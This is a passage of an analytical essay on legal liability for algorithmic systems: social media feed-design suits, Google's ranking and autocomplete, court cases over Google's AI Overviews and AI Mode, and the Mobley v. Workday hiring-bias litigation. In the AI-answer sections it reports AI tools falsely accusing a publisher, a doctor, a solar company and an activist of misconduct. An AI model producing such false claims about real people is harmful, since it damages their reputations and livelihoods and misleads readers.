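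The ruling does little to protect companies from people in K.G.M.'s position. In a footnote, the majority limited its conclusion to the "unusual facts" of a case in which the features had allegedly harmed the gunman and not the plaintiffs. Halligan and the three dissenters, a majority of the seven judges, also accepted that the families had properly alleged wrongful design. The appeal had raised the question of whether social media platforms are products under New York law, according to the New York Court of Appeals' *Case Issue Statements* (2026), and the lower court had said no. The majority's reasoning did not depend on an answer. (The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product.)

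### How long Section 230 keeps a case out of court

Section 230 protects a company much more if it ends a lawsuit early. State attorneys general have also sued Meta in federal court over the design of its platforms, and Meta tried to appeal before those cases reached trial. Meta (2025) argued to the Ninth Circuit that Section 230 gives it immunity from being sued at all. The *States' Answer Brief* (2025) replied that the court had no power to hear the appeal before a final judgment.

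In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from suit. Meta can still win on that defence, but it may first have to hand over documents, send executives to testify and go through a trial. Plaintiffs whose lawsuits get past the early stages can legally obtain internal records like those Haugen leaked, even if they later lose.

The same month, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were at trial against Meta, trying to prove that the company had designed Instagram and Facebook to keep young users hooked. Meta said it faced theoretical penalties of $1.4 trillion, Fortune (2026) reported.

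Massachusetts's highest court had let a similar state lawsuit proceed in April. It held that Section 230 protects a company from claims over harm from users' posts, but that the state's claims were about Meta's own conduct in designing the platform. Meta included that opinion in the *Appendix to Extension Application* (2026) it filed with the US Supreme Court. Other judges have read Section 230 more broadly. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that it protected the dating app Grindr.

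### Whether content and design can be separated

Goldman thinks the distinction behind the K.G.M. verdict is "illusory". He argues that social media consists of other people's content, and that a company deciding how to arrange it is making a publisher's editorial decisions. He also warns that companies may have to rebuild their services in ways that hurt people who had no voice at the trial, including communities that depend on social media.

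Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, imagines an Instagram where every post is a video of paint drying, but the infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications are the same. He argues that nobody would become addicted, so the harm must come from the content. Platformer imagines the reverse, a feed still full of posts about self-harm and eating disorders, but where people have to tap a button to see each post, videos don't play automatically and there are no notifications. It argues that fewer people would come to harm, even though the posts would be the same.

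Masnick's example shows that infinite scroll does no harm on its own, but it could still be a cause of harm. A match can't start a fire without oxygen, yet investigators still blame the person who lit the match. If it takes both gripping posts and an endless feed to keep a child awake until three in the morning, both are causes, and a court can ask whether the company was careless in building the feed.

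In a model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a feed can leave a user worse off even if none of its posts is harmful. It can do this by keeping her scrolling on impulse through worthless posts, so no one could fairly blame any single post for the result.

The legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky objects that all media try to keep people's attention, as television series and novels do with cliffhangers. But a novel ends, and its cliffhangers are the same for every reader. The *Judicial Primer on Algorithmic Harms* (2026) from STRIPED, a Harvard public health group, describes feeds that adjust continuously to each person's scrolls, pauses and clicks. It argues that infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications encourage repeated use regardless of the content. This supports treating feeds differently from novels, though it does not settle how much harm feeds do.

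The reply to Masnick works better for autoplay than for ranking. A company can turn off autoplay and leave every video available in the same order, but changing a ranking changes which posts people see. Platformer concedes that rewriting an algorithm to promote only educational material would change both content and design.

R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, accepts that companies should be liable for careless design in cases like Lemmon v. Snap. But it argues that making them liable whenever their software recommends something harmful would give them a reason to recommend less and to remove more material that is controversial but lawful. Small companies may delete more because they are less able than large ones to afford years of litigation.

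R Street would also make a plaintiff name the decision at fault, show that the company could have foreseen the danger and reasonably guarded against it, and prove that this failure caused the injury. A plaintiff could meet much of this test in the case of Facebook's old weight on angry reactions, because the company had measured the risk and later removed the weight without losing activity. Proving that the weight had injured a particular person would be much harder. Even then, a court that held Facebook liable would be penalising it for how it ranked lawful speech, which R Street wants judges to avoid.

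### Ranking as speech, and ranking as a product

In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila of the federal court in San Jose refused a request by Meta, Google and TikTok to block a California law, SB 976, while their lawsuits continued. The law bars companies from showing children personalised feeds without a parent's consent, and requires them to limit children to an hour a day of such feeds by default. Davila refused because the companies had not shown that their feeds were "expressive". He wrote that the companies rely on algorithms to predict what users will find engaging, and that a decision to rely on the algorithms' "number-crunching capabilities" is "not an expressive judgment".

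In Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), Masnick criticises the decision. The Supreme Court left open in Moody whether the First Amendment protects such feeds, and he thinks Davila and a few other judges have wrongly treated that as permission to deny them protection. His argument has some merit, because someone at a company still decides whether to score posts on comments, clicks or survey answers. An editor who decided to print whatever sold best would also be making a judgement.

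A choice can be deliberate without expressing anything. Facebook's managers chose to reward comments of every kind, without intending any particular message for any user's feed. They can be responsible for that choice whether or not it counts as speech, though the First Amendment affects what a court or legislature may do about it.

The rulings in Anderson and San Jose are in tension. In Anderson, TikTok lost Section 230 protection because its recommendations were its own speech. In San Jose, Davila doubted that the companies' feeds were speech at all, which weakened their First Amendment defence. A company that lost both arguments would have no protection left, the reverse of the 2025 decision in the Buffalo case. A court could reach that result consistently only by treating ranking as conduct, much as the Ninth Circuit treated Snapchat's speed filter. Jurors in Los Angeles treated infinite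 scroll and autoplay as conduct, but their instructions did not allow them to treat recommendations the same way.

On 17 September 2026, a German court held Meta liable for fake adverts because of how its algorithms work.

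## Google's search results, suggestions and AI answers

In May 2026 another German court held Google liable for accusations that its software had written about two publishing companies and shown above the search results.

A Google search page can now contain a ranked list of other people's pages, suggestions based on what other people have typed, and an answer written by Google's AI model. Google supplies all of the wording in the answer but little of it in the list. Complaints about these outputs often come from affected persons, whose names someone else searched for.

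### What a search ranker is built to find

Google wants its ranker to put relevant, good-quality pages first, and each proxy it uses for relevance and quality reflects people's judgements.

Links are the oldest proxy. In 1998 Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, described PageRank, which scores a page by the links that point to it. A link from a high-scoring page counts for more, and each page divides its influence among all the pages it links to. Every link began as somebody's decision, but not always an honest one, because website owners soon learned to buy and swap links.

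Clicks are another proxy. If searchers keep skipping the top result and choosing the one below it, the order is probably wrong. But a click on a search result, like a click in a feed, may only show that the title was tempting.

Google also pays thousands of people, through contractors, to rate sample results. They follow long guidelines to judge how trustworthy a page is and how well it meets the searcher's needs, with higher standards for topics such as health and money. Google says that a rating does not directly move a page up or down. It uses the ratings to compare versions of the ranker, and evidence in the US government's antitrust case against the company showed that it also trains some ranking models on them.

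The wording of the guidelines can therefore decide which ranker people get. Suppose that engineers are testing two versions on the query "knee pain". Version A lists a patients' forum, a hospital's page and a shop, in that order, and version B puts the hospital above the forum. The engineers add the raters' mark for the top result, half the mark for the next and a third of the mark for the last. (The numbers and the formula are invented.)

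| What the guidelines stress | Hospital | Forum | Shop | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expertise | 90 | 50 | 30 | 105 | 125 |
| First-hand experience | 60 | 90 | 30 | 130 | 115 |

Under the first set of guidelines the company launches version B, and under the second it launches version A. Whoever wrote the guidelines had already settled what counts as a good answer, so it is incomplete to say that "the algorithm decided" between this forum and this hospital, even though nobody at the company has to form a view about either.

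### A ranking rule that favoured Google's own service

Brin and Page warned in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would tend to favour advertisers over searchers. The conflict of interest was more direct in the best-known European case about Google's ranking, because Google ran a price-comparison service that competed with sites in its search results.

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion over this service. It found that Google displayed its own comparison results in a prominent box with pictures, and did not apply to them the ranking algorithms that pushed rival comparison sites down. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on the fourth page of results, where few people look.

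Google argued that it had improved its results for users. Demoting comparison sites that mostly copy material from elsewhere is a defensible way to do that, and a company might do it in good faith, but exempting its own service from the rule is much harder to defend. The EU's Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024. The judges said that a dominant company does not break competition law just by favouring its own products, but that Google's treatment of its rivals was discriminatory in the circumstances of this market.

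Responsibility is unusually easy to assign in this case because Google chose the rule, could change it, profited from it and paid the fine. Google could also see how the rule affected traffic, while its rivals could see only that they were losing visitors.

### Who answers for a list of links

Most complaints about search results come from people who object to what a listed page reveals about them. In 2010 a Spaniard, Mario Costeja González, complained that a search for his name led to two newspaper notices from 1998. The notices advertised a property auction to recover his social security debts, a matter he had long since resolved. Spain's data protection authority let the newspaper keep the notices, which it had published lawfully, but ordered Google to remove the links.

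In Google Spain (2014), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google is a "controller" under data protection law because it decides why and how its search engine collects, indexes and ranks personal data. Google had objected that it had no control over such data on other people's websites. A search for someone's name also assembles a profile of them from scattered pages, which the newspaper in the case had not done. People can therefore ask Google to remove links from the results for their names, even if the pages are accurate and lawful. Google can refuse if the public's interest is strong enough, for example because the person has a role in public life.

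In Google v Defteros (2022), Australia's highest court took a narrower view of Google's role. George Defteros, a Melbourne lawyer, sued for defamation over a link to a 2004 newspaper article about criminal charges that prosecutors later dropped. Google had refused his 2016 request to remove the link. Lower courts awarded him A$40,000, but the High Court reversed the award by five votes to two. The majority held that Google was not a publisher because it had helped people find the article but had not taken part in communicating its contents. The two dissenting judges thought that leading searchers to the article was enough to make Google a publisher.

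The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Costeja González objected to the search results Google had assembled under his name, while Defteros objected to a newspaper's article. Still, Google knew about Defteros's complaint after 2016 and could have removed the link. Under the majority's reasoning, it had no duty in defamation law even to consider doing so.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a middle position in a 2018 judgment. It held that a search engine need not check pages before listing them, because nobody could find their way around the internet without search engines, and because Google usually has no contact with a page's author and so cannot investigate a dispute. Google has to act only once someone gives it specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first sight. This rule fits the ordinary conditions for blame better than the Australian one, because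 it makes Google answerable once it has both knowledge and control.

### Suggestions made from other people's searches

The German judges had worked out the importance of notice in an earlier case about autocomplete. A businessman and his company complained that when people typed his name, Google suggested adding "Scientology" and "fraud". Google's software had picked up both words from earlier searches. Lower courts found no defamation because a suggestion showed only what other people had searched for. In May 2013 the Federal Court of Justice disagreed because users would expect a real connection between the man and the words.

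A later judgment by a regional court (*Landgericht*) in Munich, LG München I (2026), restates the reasoning. Google's program processed other people's searches and formed combinations of words, rather than just passing the searches on, so the suggestions were Google's own and it was in principle responsible for them. But offering suggestions is lawful, and Google's wrong was failing to prevent a harmful one. The judges therefore limited its liability to what it could reasonably be expected to prevent, which usually means suggestions that someone has told it about.

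This is a sensible way to divide responsibility among so many people. Each person who typed "fraud" after the man's name may only have wanted to know whether a rumour was true, and none of them could remove the suggestion. Google could remove it, but could hardly have checked every pairing of a name and a word in advance. The rule's weakness is that a suggestion may do its damage before the affected person finds out about it. A suggestion may also reinforce itself if people who had never heard the rumour click on it and the software counts their clicks as further interest.

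### An answer that none of the sources gave

In January 2026, Google suggested "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam", to people who typed "Verlagshaus24", the trading name of a Munich publishing house. UTS (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, points out that anyone who chose this suggestion got an AI Overview, the summary that Google's model writes at the top of many results pages. The overview began "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices.

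The text accused the publishing house and a subsidiary of luring customers into subscriptions, changing names to avoid detection and ignoring letters, and it advised readers what to do about the scam. Its first listed source was a law firm's warning about a different business. The warning mentioned neither publisher, and none of the linked pages connected them with that business.

The publishers asked for an injunction, and on 28 May 2026 LG München I granted most of it. The judges held that the overview was Google's own statement. It had its own wording and structure, and it made claims that no linked page made. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence the algorithms behind it. Under the German rule the judges applied, a person who causes such a violation must stop it even if they were not at fault. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno,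 2026) describes the theory of liability as far from ordinary, although the falsehood itself was ordinary.

Google asked for the lighter treatment that the Federal Court of Justice gives to links and suggestions. The judges refused for several reasons. Google can check an overview against the pages it draws on without contacting anyone. People need search to use the web well, but they don't need overviews. And if Google were not liable for an overview, the publishers might have no one to sue, because the owners of the linked pages had never made the accusations.

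Google's main defence was that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The judges compared these users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. German courts hold a publisher liable for a false headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it. The overview likewise made a complete statement and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that an overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link behind it. This seems right, because Google offers overviews to save people from reading several pages, so it can't reasonably rely on them to read those pages anyway.

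The judges considered whether Google's duty to check might begin only after a complaint, as with autocomplete, but the publishers' lawyers had complained on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not handle complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they then filled in. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, the overview had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the other business. The judges granted the injunction anyway, because Google had made no binding promise and the old text might come back.

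Each breach could cost Google up to €250,000. Google won on two of the statements, including one that the publisher worked with a debt collector, but has to pay 80% of the court costs. Connor, reporting for the broadcaster DW in June, quoted Google as saying that the "vast majority" of overviews are accurate and that it would appeal. Even if most overviews are accurate, that is little help to a company described in an inaccurate one.

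### Courts in Aachen and Berlin

A doctor in Aachen had a similar experience in August, according to Pfitzer (2026), *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*. A colleague searched for the doctor's name with the German word for suspension from work. Google's AI Mode, which answers questions at greater length, said the doctor had been suspended, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment lawsuits. All of these concerned another former professor.

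The doctor wrote to Google the same day, but Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter also failed. On 24 September the Aachen Regional Court followed the Munich reasoning and banned the statements. The court said Google could easily have checked them by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have shown that they were false. The AI had just confused two professors, so it might not have caught the error, but an employee could have done so by reading the sources.

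A Berlin court reached the opposite result on 1 June, four days after the Munich ruling. A company in a perfume group complained that when people asked for "fragrance twins", Google's AI texts listed cheap imitations of its brands. LG Berlin II (2026) found no trademark infringement. In its view, Google only provided the technical means for showing content from other websites, and did not steer what the texts said or present them as its own advertising.

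Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Munich and Berlin judgments, prefers the Berlin approach. It argues that AI answers depend on users' questions and outside sources, and that treating each answer as the search company's own statement could lead to too much content being removed. It also suggests that the duty to check content after a complaint may matter more to search companies than whether an overview counts as their own statement. For links, this duty covers only obvious violations, but the Munich court did not apply that limit to AI overviews.

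The two courts answered different legal questions. A company "uses" a trademark only if it controls the use and makes it part of its own commercial communication, which is a stricter test than whether it caused a false accusation. The perfume texts also summarised comparisons that were on other websites, while the Munich overview contained claims that were on none. The perfume company had made clear that it was not complaining that Google failed to act after being notified. Google still steers the content to some degree, because it chose the model, the sources the model could draw on and the instructions for summarising them, even though it did not pick the perfumes.

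Companies may also be able to use competition law against false AI answers. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that the Frankfurt Regional Court has accepted that such answers can, under certain conditions, unlawfully impede a competitor.

### Two American lawsuits

The complainants in Munich and Aachen wanted Google to stop, so they did not have to prove fault, whereas Americans who sue for damages generally do. But Section 230 may be less of an obstacle for those Americans than it was for people suing over feeds. The law professors Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that it does not protect AI-generated content, because no other person posted it.

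Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, the company's sales staff had noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. Customers said they had backed out after reading on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. There had been no such lawsuit. Few victims of a false search answer have this kind of evidence that it lost them business. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* adds that four of the company's officers are also suing and that the case moved to federal court. The plaintiffs allege in their complaint that none of the sources Google cited supported the claim.

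Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has a harder case to prove. He sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements from its AI tools, including false claims that he had sexually assaulted women and shot a man. He had previously sued Meta over its chatbot, then dropped that case (Claims Journal, 2026). Google asked the court to dismiss his lawsuit, arguing that he had deliberately misused its tools to produce falsehoods and had not named "a single person who was actually misled" (Brittain, 2025). His lawyer called this "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming".

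On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. She did not decide whether Google was liable, because Delaware law required her at this stage to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true and to ask only whether he could possibly win.

Some of those allegations are weak. Starbuck relies on the output of Google's own AI for his claims that false statements about him reached 2,843,917 people and that Google had engineered a bias against him. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to believe a system he accuses of constantly making things up. Adams let the claims stand until there is evidence. Google's records would be much better evidence on both questions, and the ruling gives Starbuck a chance to ask for them.

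Google also relied on its warnings that AI answers may be wrong. A similar defence worked for OpenAI in 2025, when a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim by Mark Walters, a radio host, over a false answer from ChatGPT. But that court had evidence of which warnings the reader had seen. Adams did not know what Google's warnings said, how prominent they were or whether people who looked up Starbuck had seen them, so she left the issue for later.

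Starbuck's complaints to Google give him a stronger argument than Walters had. He says that he publicly alerted the company to false statements in December 2023, that an employee wrote to him about them, and that the legal department received two letters from him in summer 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared. If that is true, Google can hardly claim it didn't know its tools were producing falsehoods about him.

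But it may not be enough. Both sides accept for now that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must show that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Under American law, the particular people responsible for the publication must have had that state of mind, not just the company as a whole. Google argued that letters to its lawyers did not prove what its engineers knew. Adams replied that running such tools is "certainly a team effort", and that she could not yet rule out that the lawyers were among those responsible. The employee who had tried to help Starbuck wrote to him in February 2024 that she had not succeeded and had resigned the day before.

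## Job applicants screened by Workday's software

Google both built and ran the tools that wrote about Robby Starbuck, so he has only one company to blame in his lawsuit. Hiring software usually involves two companies, a vendor that builds it and an employer that uses it, and each can blame the other when the software rejects applicants unfairly. Since 2023, a federal court in San Francisco has been hearing Mobley v. Workday, a case about whether rejected applicants can hold the vendor liable.

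Workday, a Californian company, sells staff management software to more than 11,500 organisations. According to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026), the plaintiffs cite a Workday witness's testimony that people sent more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting product in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers.

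### What the employer sets and what the vendor sets

An applicant typically sees a job on a site such as LinkedIn, clicks through to a Workday page on the employer's website, creates an account and uploads a CV. The employer writes the job posting and decides which of Workday's AI features to turn on. One of these, Candidate Skills Match, extracts the skills named in the posting and the CV and compares them. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) explains that the employer then sees a rating of "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or a note that the score is pending or unavailable.

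Two other features, Spotlight and Fetch, come from HiredScore, a company Workday acquired. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a job opening, and Fetch finds past applicants who might suit a new opening.

The objective of a skills match is similarity to the job posting, a proxy for how well someone would do the job. The employer controls the posting, while the vendor's engineers determine how the software recognises skills and grades matches. Either a badly written posting or a badly built model could lead the software to grade a good applicant "low".

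The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, so it learns to favour applicants who resemble current employees. They also allege that a feature called Workday Assessment Connector can detect that an employer disfavours candidates from some group and then recommend fewer of them. Workday denies training its AI this way, and its lawyers told the court that the connector only links employers to other companies' AI.

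If the plaintiffs are right, the software's real objective is to match earlier hiring decisions, and it would copy a manager's prejudices much as an essay-marking engine copies the habits of human markers. It could do this without data on anyone's race or age, because a graduation year suggests age and attendance at a historically Black college suggests race.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

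American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral excludes one group much more than another, whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in 1971 in Griggs v. Duke Power, where a company had required high school diplomas and test scores for jobs that didn't need them. In 1991 Congress added disparate impact to Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work.

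An applicant has to identify the practice at issue and show that it caused a significant disparity. Under Title VII, the employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally good alternative that would have excluded fewer people. The federal age discrimination law gives employers an easier defence, which is that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

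Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate is a warning sign of a disparity. Suppose a tool passes 400 of 1,000 men (40%) and 280 of 1,000 women (28%). The ratio is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70, which is below 0.80. The tool would have to pass at least 320 women to satisfy the rule.

The ratio does not depend on how many people applied. If 25 men and 25 women apply, and ten men and seven women pass, the rates are again 40% and 28%. But passing one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.80, and handing out the 17 passes at random would produce a gap at least this wide more than half the time. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, a gap this wide in the rates would almost never arise by chance. Courts therefore also look at statistical significance. The 1978 guidelines do not cover age, although statisticians can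 make the same kind of comparison for older applicants.

### Mobley's hundred applications

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college for men, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He sued Workday in February 2023. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

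The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Mobley's new allegations in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He said that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and been rejected every time. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements, he said, matched the contract work he was already doing there. He applied to another company, Unum, at 12:55 one morning and received a rejection at 1:50. Some employers also required him to take personality tests, which he said were likely to screen out people with depression or anxiety.

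Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that software was rejecting Derek Mobley for something other than his qualifications, given the number and timing of his rejections and his allegations about biased training data. At this stage, she had to assume his allegations were true.

One person's rejections are weak statistical evidence, though. In 2024 about one Workday application in 13 led to an offer. If every application had that chance, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would get no offers. With so many people applying, some would have Mobley's experience even if the software were fair. People who send 100 applications are also likely to have worse chances than average, because of their field, experience or the jobs they choose. Mobley's case therefore depends on what happened to large numbers of other applicants.

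### When a vendor becomes an agent

Workday argued that the discrimination laws cover employers and employment agencies, and that a software vendor is neither. Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 she held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate to it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

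Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from people. In an earlier case, an appeals court had held a benefits administrator liable for using life expectancy tables that gave men higher pensions than women. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

At the hearing, Workday's lawyers also argued that the word "agent" makes employers liable for what their agents do, but doesn't make the agents themselves liable. Lin asked about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers that buy it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an applicant could not sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew what the tool was doing. The vendor would not be liable either,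 because on Workday's reading the law did not cover it. Lin wrote that this was "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address".

The vendor in her example plainly deserves blame, so this isn't a responsibility gap in the philosophers' sense. The rejected graduates could still sue the employers for disparate impact, which requires no intent. But then the employers would pay, rather than the vendor that deceived them.

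Lin did not make every software company liable for what its customers do. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and rejects everyone over 40, she wrote, the spreadsheet's maker is not its agent, and neither is the email provider that delivers the rejections. These programs apply the employer's criteria by rote. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools, by contrast, take part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

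This distinction is harder to apply when an employer supplies examples instead of a rule. Suppose a company asks a vendor to find people like its 50 best sales staff, nearly all of whom are under 35. The employer chose the examples and the vendor chose how to measure similarity, so an older applicant's low score could result from either choice. Under Lin's test, the vendor would probably count as taking part in the decision, because the employer never decided which features should matter. Workday can still argue that its recommendations only carry out employers' preferences, but Lin left that question for a later stage.

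She dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. He argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under the precedents she had to follow, knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. He can ask to restore those claims if Workday's documents show that it intended to discriminate.

### From one applicant to more than 15,000

Four other applicants over 40 later supported Mobley with similar accounts. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action under the federal age discrimination law. People have to opt in to a collective action, and the only immediate effect of her approval was that those who might qualify would receive a notice. The collective covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since September 2020, if its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them and did not recommend them. The result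 also had to reach the employer or lead to an automatic rejection.

Workday objected that its software doesn't recommend anyone. Lin pointed out that the company's website advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations", and that a "low" skills match could amount to denying an applicant a recommendation. She left the parties to work out whether any match below "strong" would count as a denial. Workday also objected that employers choose whether to use its AI. Lin noted that the definition already excluded applicants whom the software had screened only by criteria the employer had picked, since Workday would then be in the same position as the maker of the spreadsheet.

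Employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through Workday over the period, and the company warned that notices might go to hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied, "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice."

Members of the collective do not have to show that they would have got the job. According to Lin, they can seek an order stopping the practice if they had to compete on unequal terms and will apply through Workday again. Their qualifications may still matter if they seek money.

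In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to people whom HiredScore's features had scored. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the age law protects employees but not job applicants, HR Dive reported. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing thinks commentators overstated the importance of that ruling, which mostly allowed the case to continue as before. In July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday take the question straight to the appeals court, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

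Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026 may have wider consequences for vendors. Workday argued that California's Fair Employment and Housing Act could not protect people who lived elsewhere and applied for jobs elsewhere. Lin disagreed because the company had allegedly designed and run its tools from its California headquarters. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that she also treated Workday as directly liable under that law for its own part in screening. Its liability therefore does not depend on whether its customers are liable.

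She also declined to dismiss a claim that the software screens people out for signs of illness, such as medical leave. The table shows the status of the main claims.

| Claim against Workday | Outcome so far |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact under federal law, as the employers' agent | Continues |
| Discrimination under California law | Continues after the June 2026 ruling |
| Liability as an employment agency | Lin dismissed it in July 2024 because Workday does not find candidates |
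| Intentional discrimination | Lin dismissed it in July 2024 for lack of alleged intent |
| Disparate impact on Asian American applicants | Lin dismissed it in June 2026 because the plaintiffs had added it without permission |
| Liability as an employer that uses the tools in its own hiring | Lin dismissed it in June 2026 for the same reason |

### What the plaintiffs still have to prove

No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates against anyone. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

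Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings. Workday mainly argues that it only supplies software and made none of the hiring decisions at issue. It also argues that its three features came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them separately. It says that for most of the 15,000 applicants, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on whether the software caused the rejections.

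Workday also points out that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, because if older people do equally badly where the AI is off, the AI may not be the reason for their rejections. But these are individual accounts, not rejection rates. A much better test would compare how older and younger applicants fared at the same employers before and after those employers turned on a feature.

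Workday also argues that recruiters and managers decide whom to reject, so the court could only judge whether Workday acted as an agent one job at a time. Combining results from different employers can indeed mislead, as these invented figures show.

| Employer | Applicants under 40 who passed | Applicants 40 or over who passed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| B | 40 of 200 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
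| Both together | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) |

The combined ratio is 0.59, well below four-fifths, even though each employer passed older and younger applicants at the same rate, because more older people applied to the employer that rejects most applicants. A statistician can correct for this by comparing applicants for the same job and then combining those comparisons. The risk of a misleading ratio justifies careful analysis, but hardly 15,000 separate lawsuits. Lin wrote in 2025 that a common practice can have a provable overall effect even if the effect varies between employers.

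The plaintiffs may be unable to get the best evidence. Workday says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). But in June 2026 the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs cannot check that assurance against the results. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* notes that the court did order Workday to hand over its workforce reports to the government, because they might show what the company knew about disparities from using its tools. Letting companies consult lawyers privately about possible problems is defensible, but a company that relies on its tests to reassure the public should be willing to publish some of the results.

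### Who is in control, and who pays

Workday told HR Dive that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes". Constellation Research, a consultancy, urged other vendors to support Workday in court because the employer is ultimately in charge. An employer can turn the features off, or read every application and ignore the scores. But experiments have found that recruiters often follow an AI's biased advice, so employers may have little control in practice.

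Employers can object that they cannot inspect the model and must trust the vendor's tests. Each employer also sees only its own applicants, so it may have too few to tell bias from chance. Workday could find a pattern more easily because it hosts data from thousands of employers, but its contracts forbid it to look at applicants' confidential data without a court order. These contracts protect applicants' privacy, but as a result the companies best placed to discover bias may never look for it.

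Contracts can also determine which company bears the cost. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover the other's losses from a lawsuit. A large employer may be able to demand this promise from its vendor, while a small one may have to accept standard terms that limit what the vendor will pay. Suppose an employer pays $200,000 a year for a screening tool, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If rejected applicants win $5 million from the employer, it can recover only $200,000 from the vendor and must pay the other $4.8 million itself, even if the fault was in the model.

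Such a contract binds only the two companies that signed it. Under Lin's ruling, applicants can sue the vendor directly, and the cap does not limit what they can win. This gives the vendor a stronger reason to fix a biased model, though it may still try to recover what it pays from its customers. Employers also remain liable for discrimination in their own hiring. Mobley sued only Workday, so none of the companies that rejected him has had to defend its decision in this case.

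### Federal retreat and local rules

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported Mobley's argument about vendors in a 2024 brief. But it had not brought its own case over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases lower priority. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC has also deleted its guidance on testing hiring algorithms for adverse effects.

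An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves. But they have to pay for lawyers and experts or find a firm willing to take the risk, and many do not know that software has scored them.

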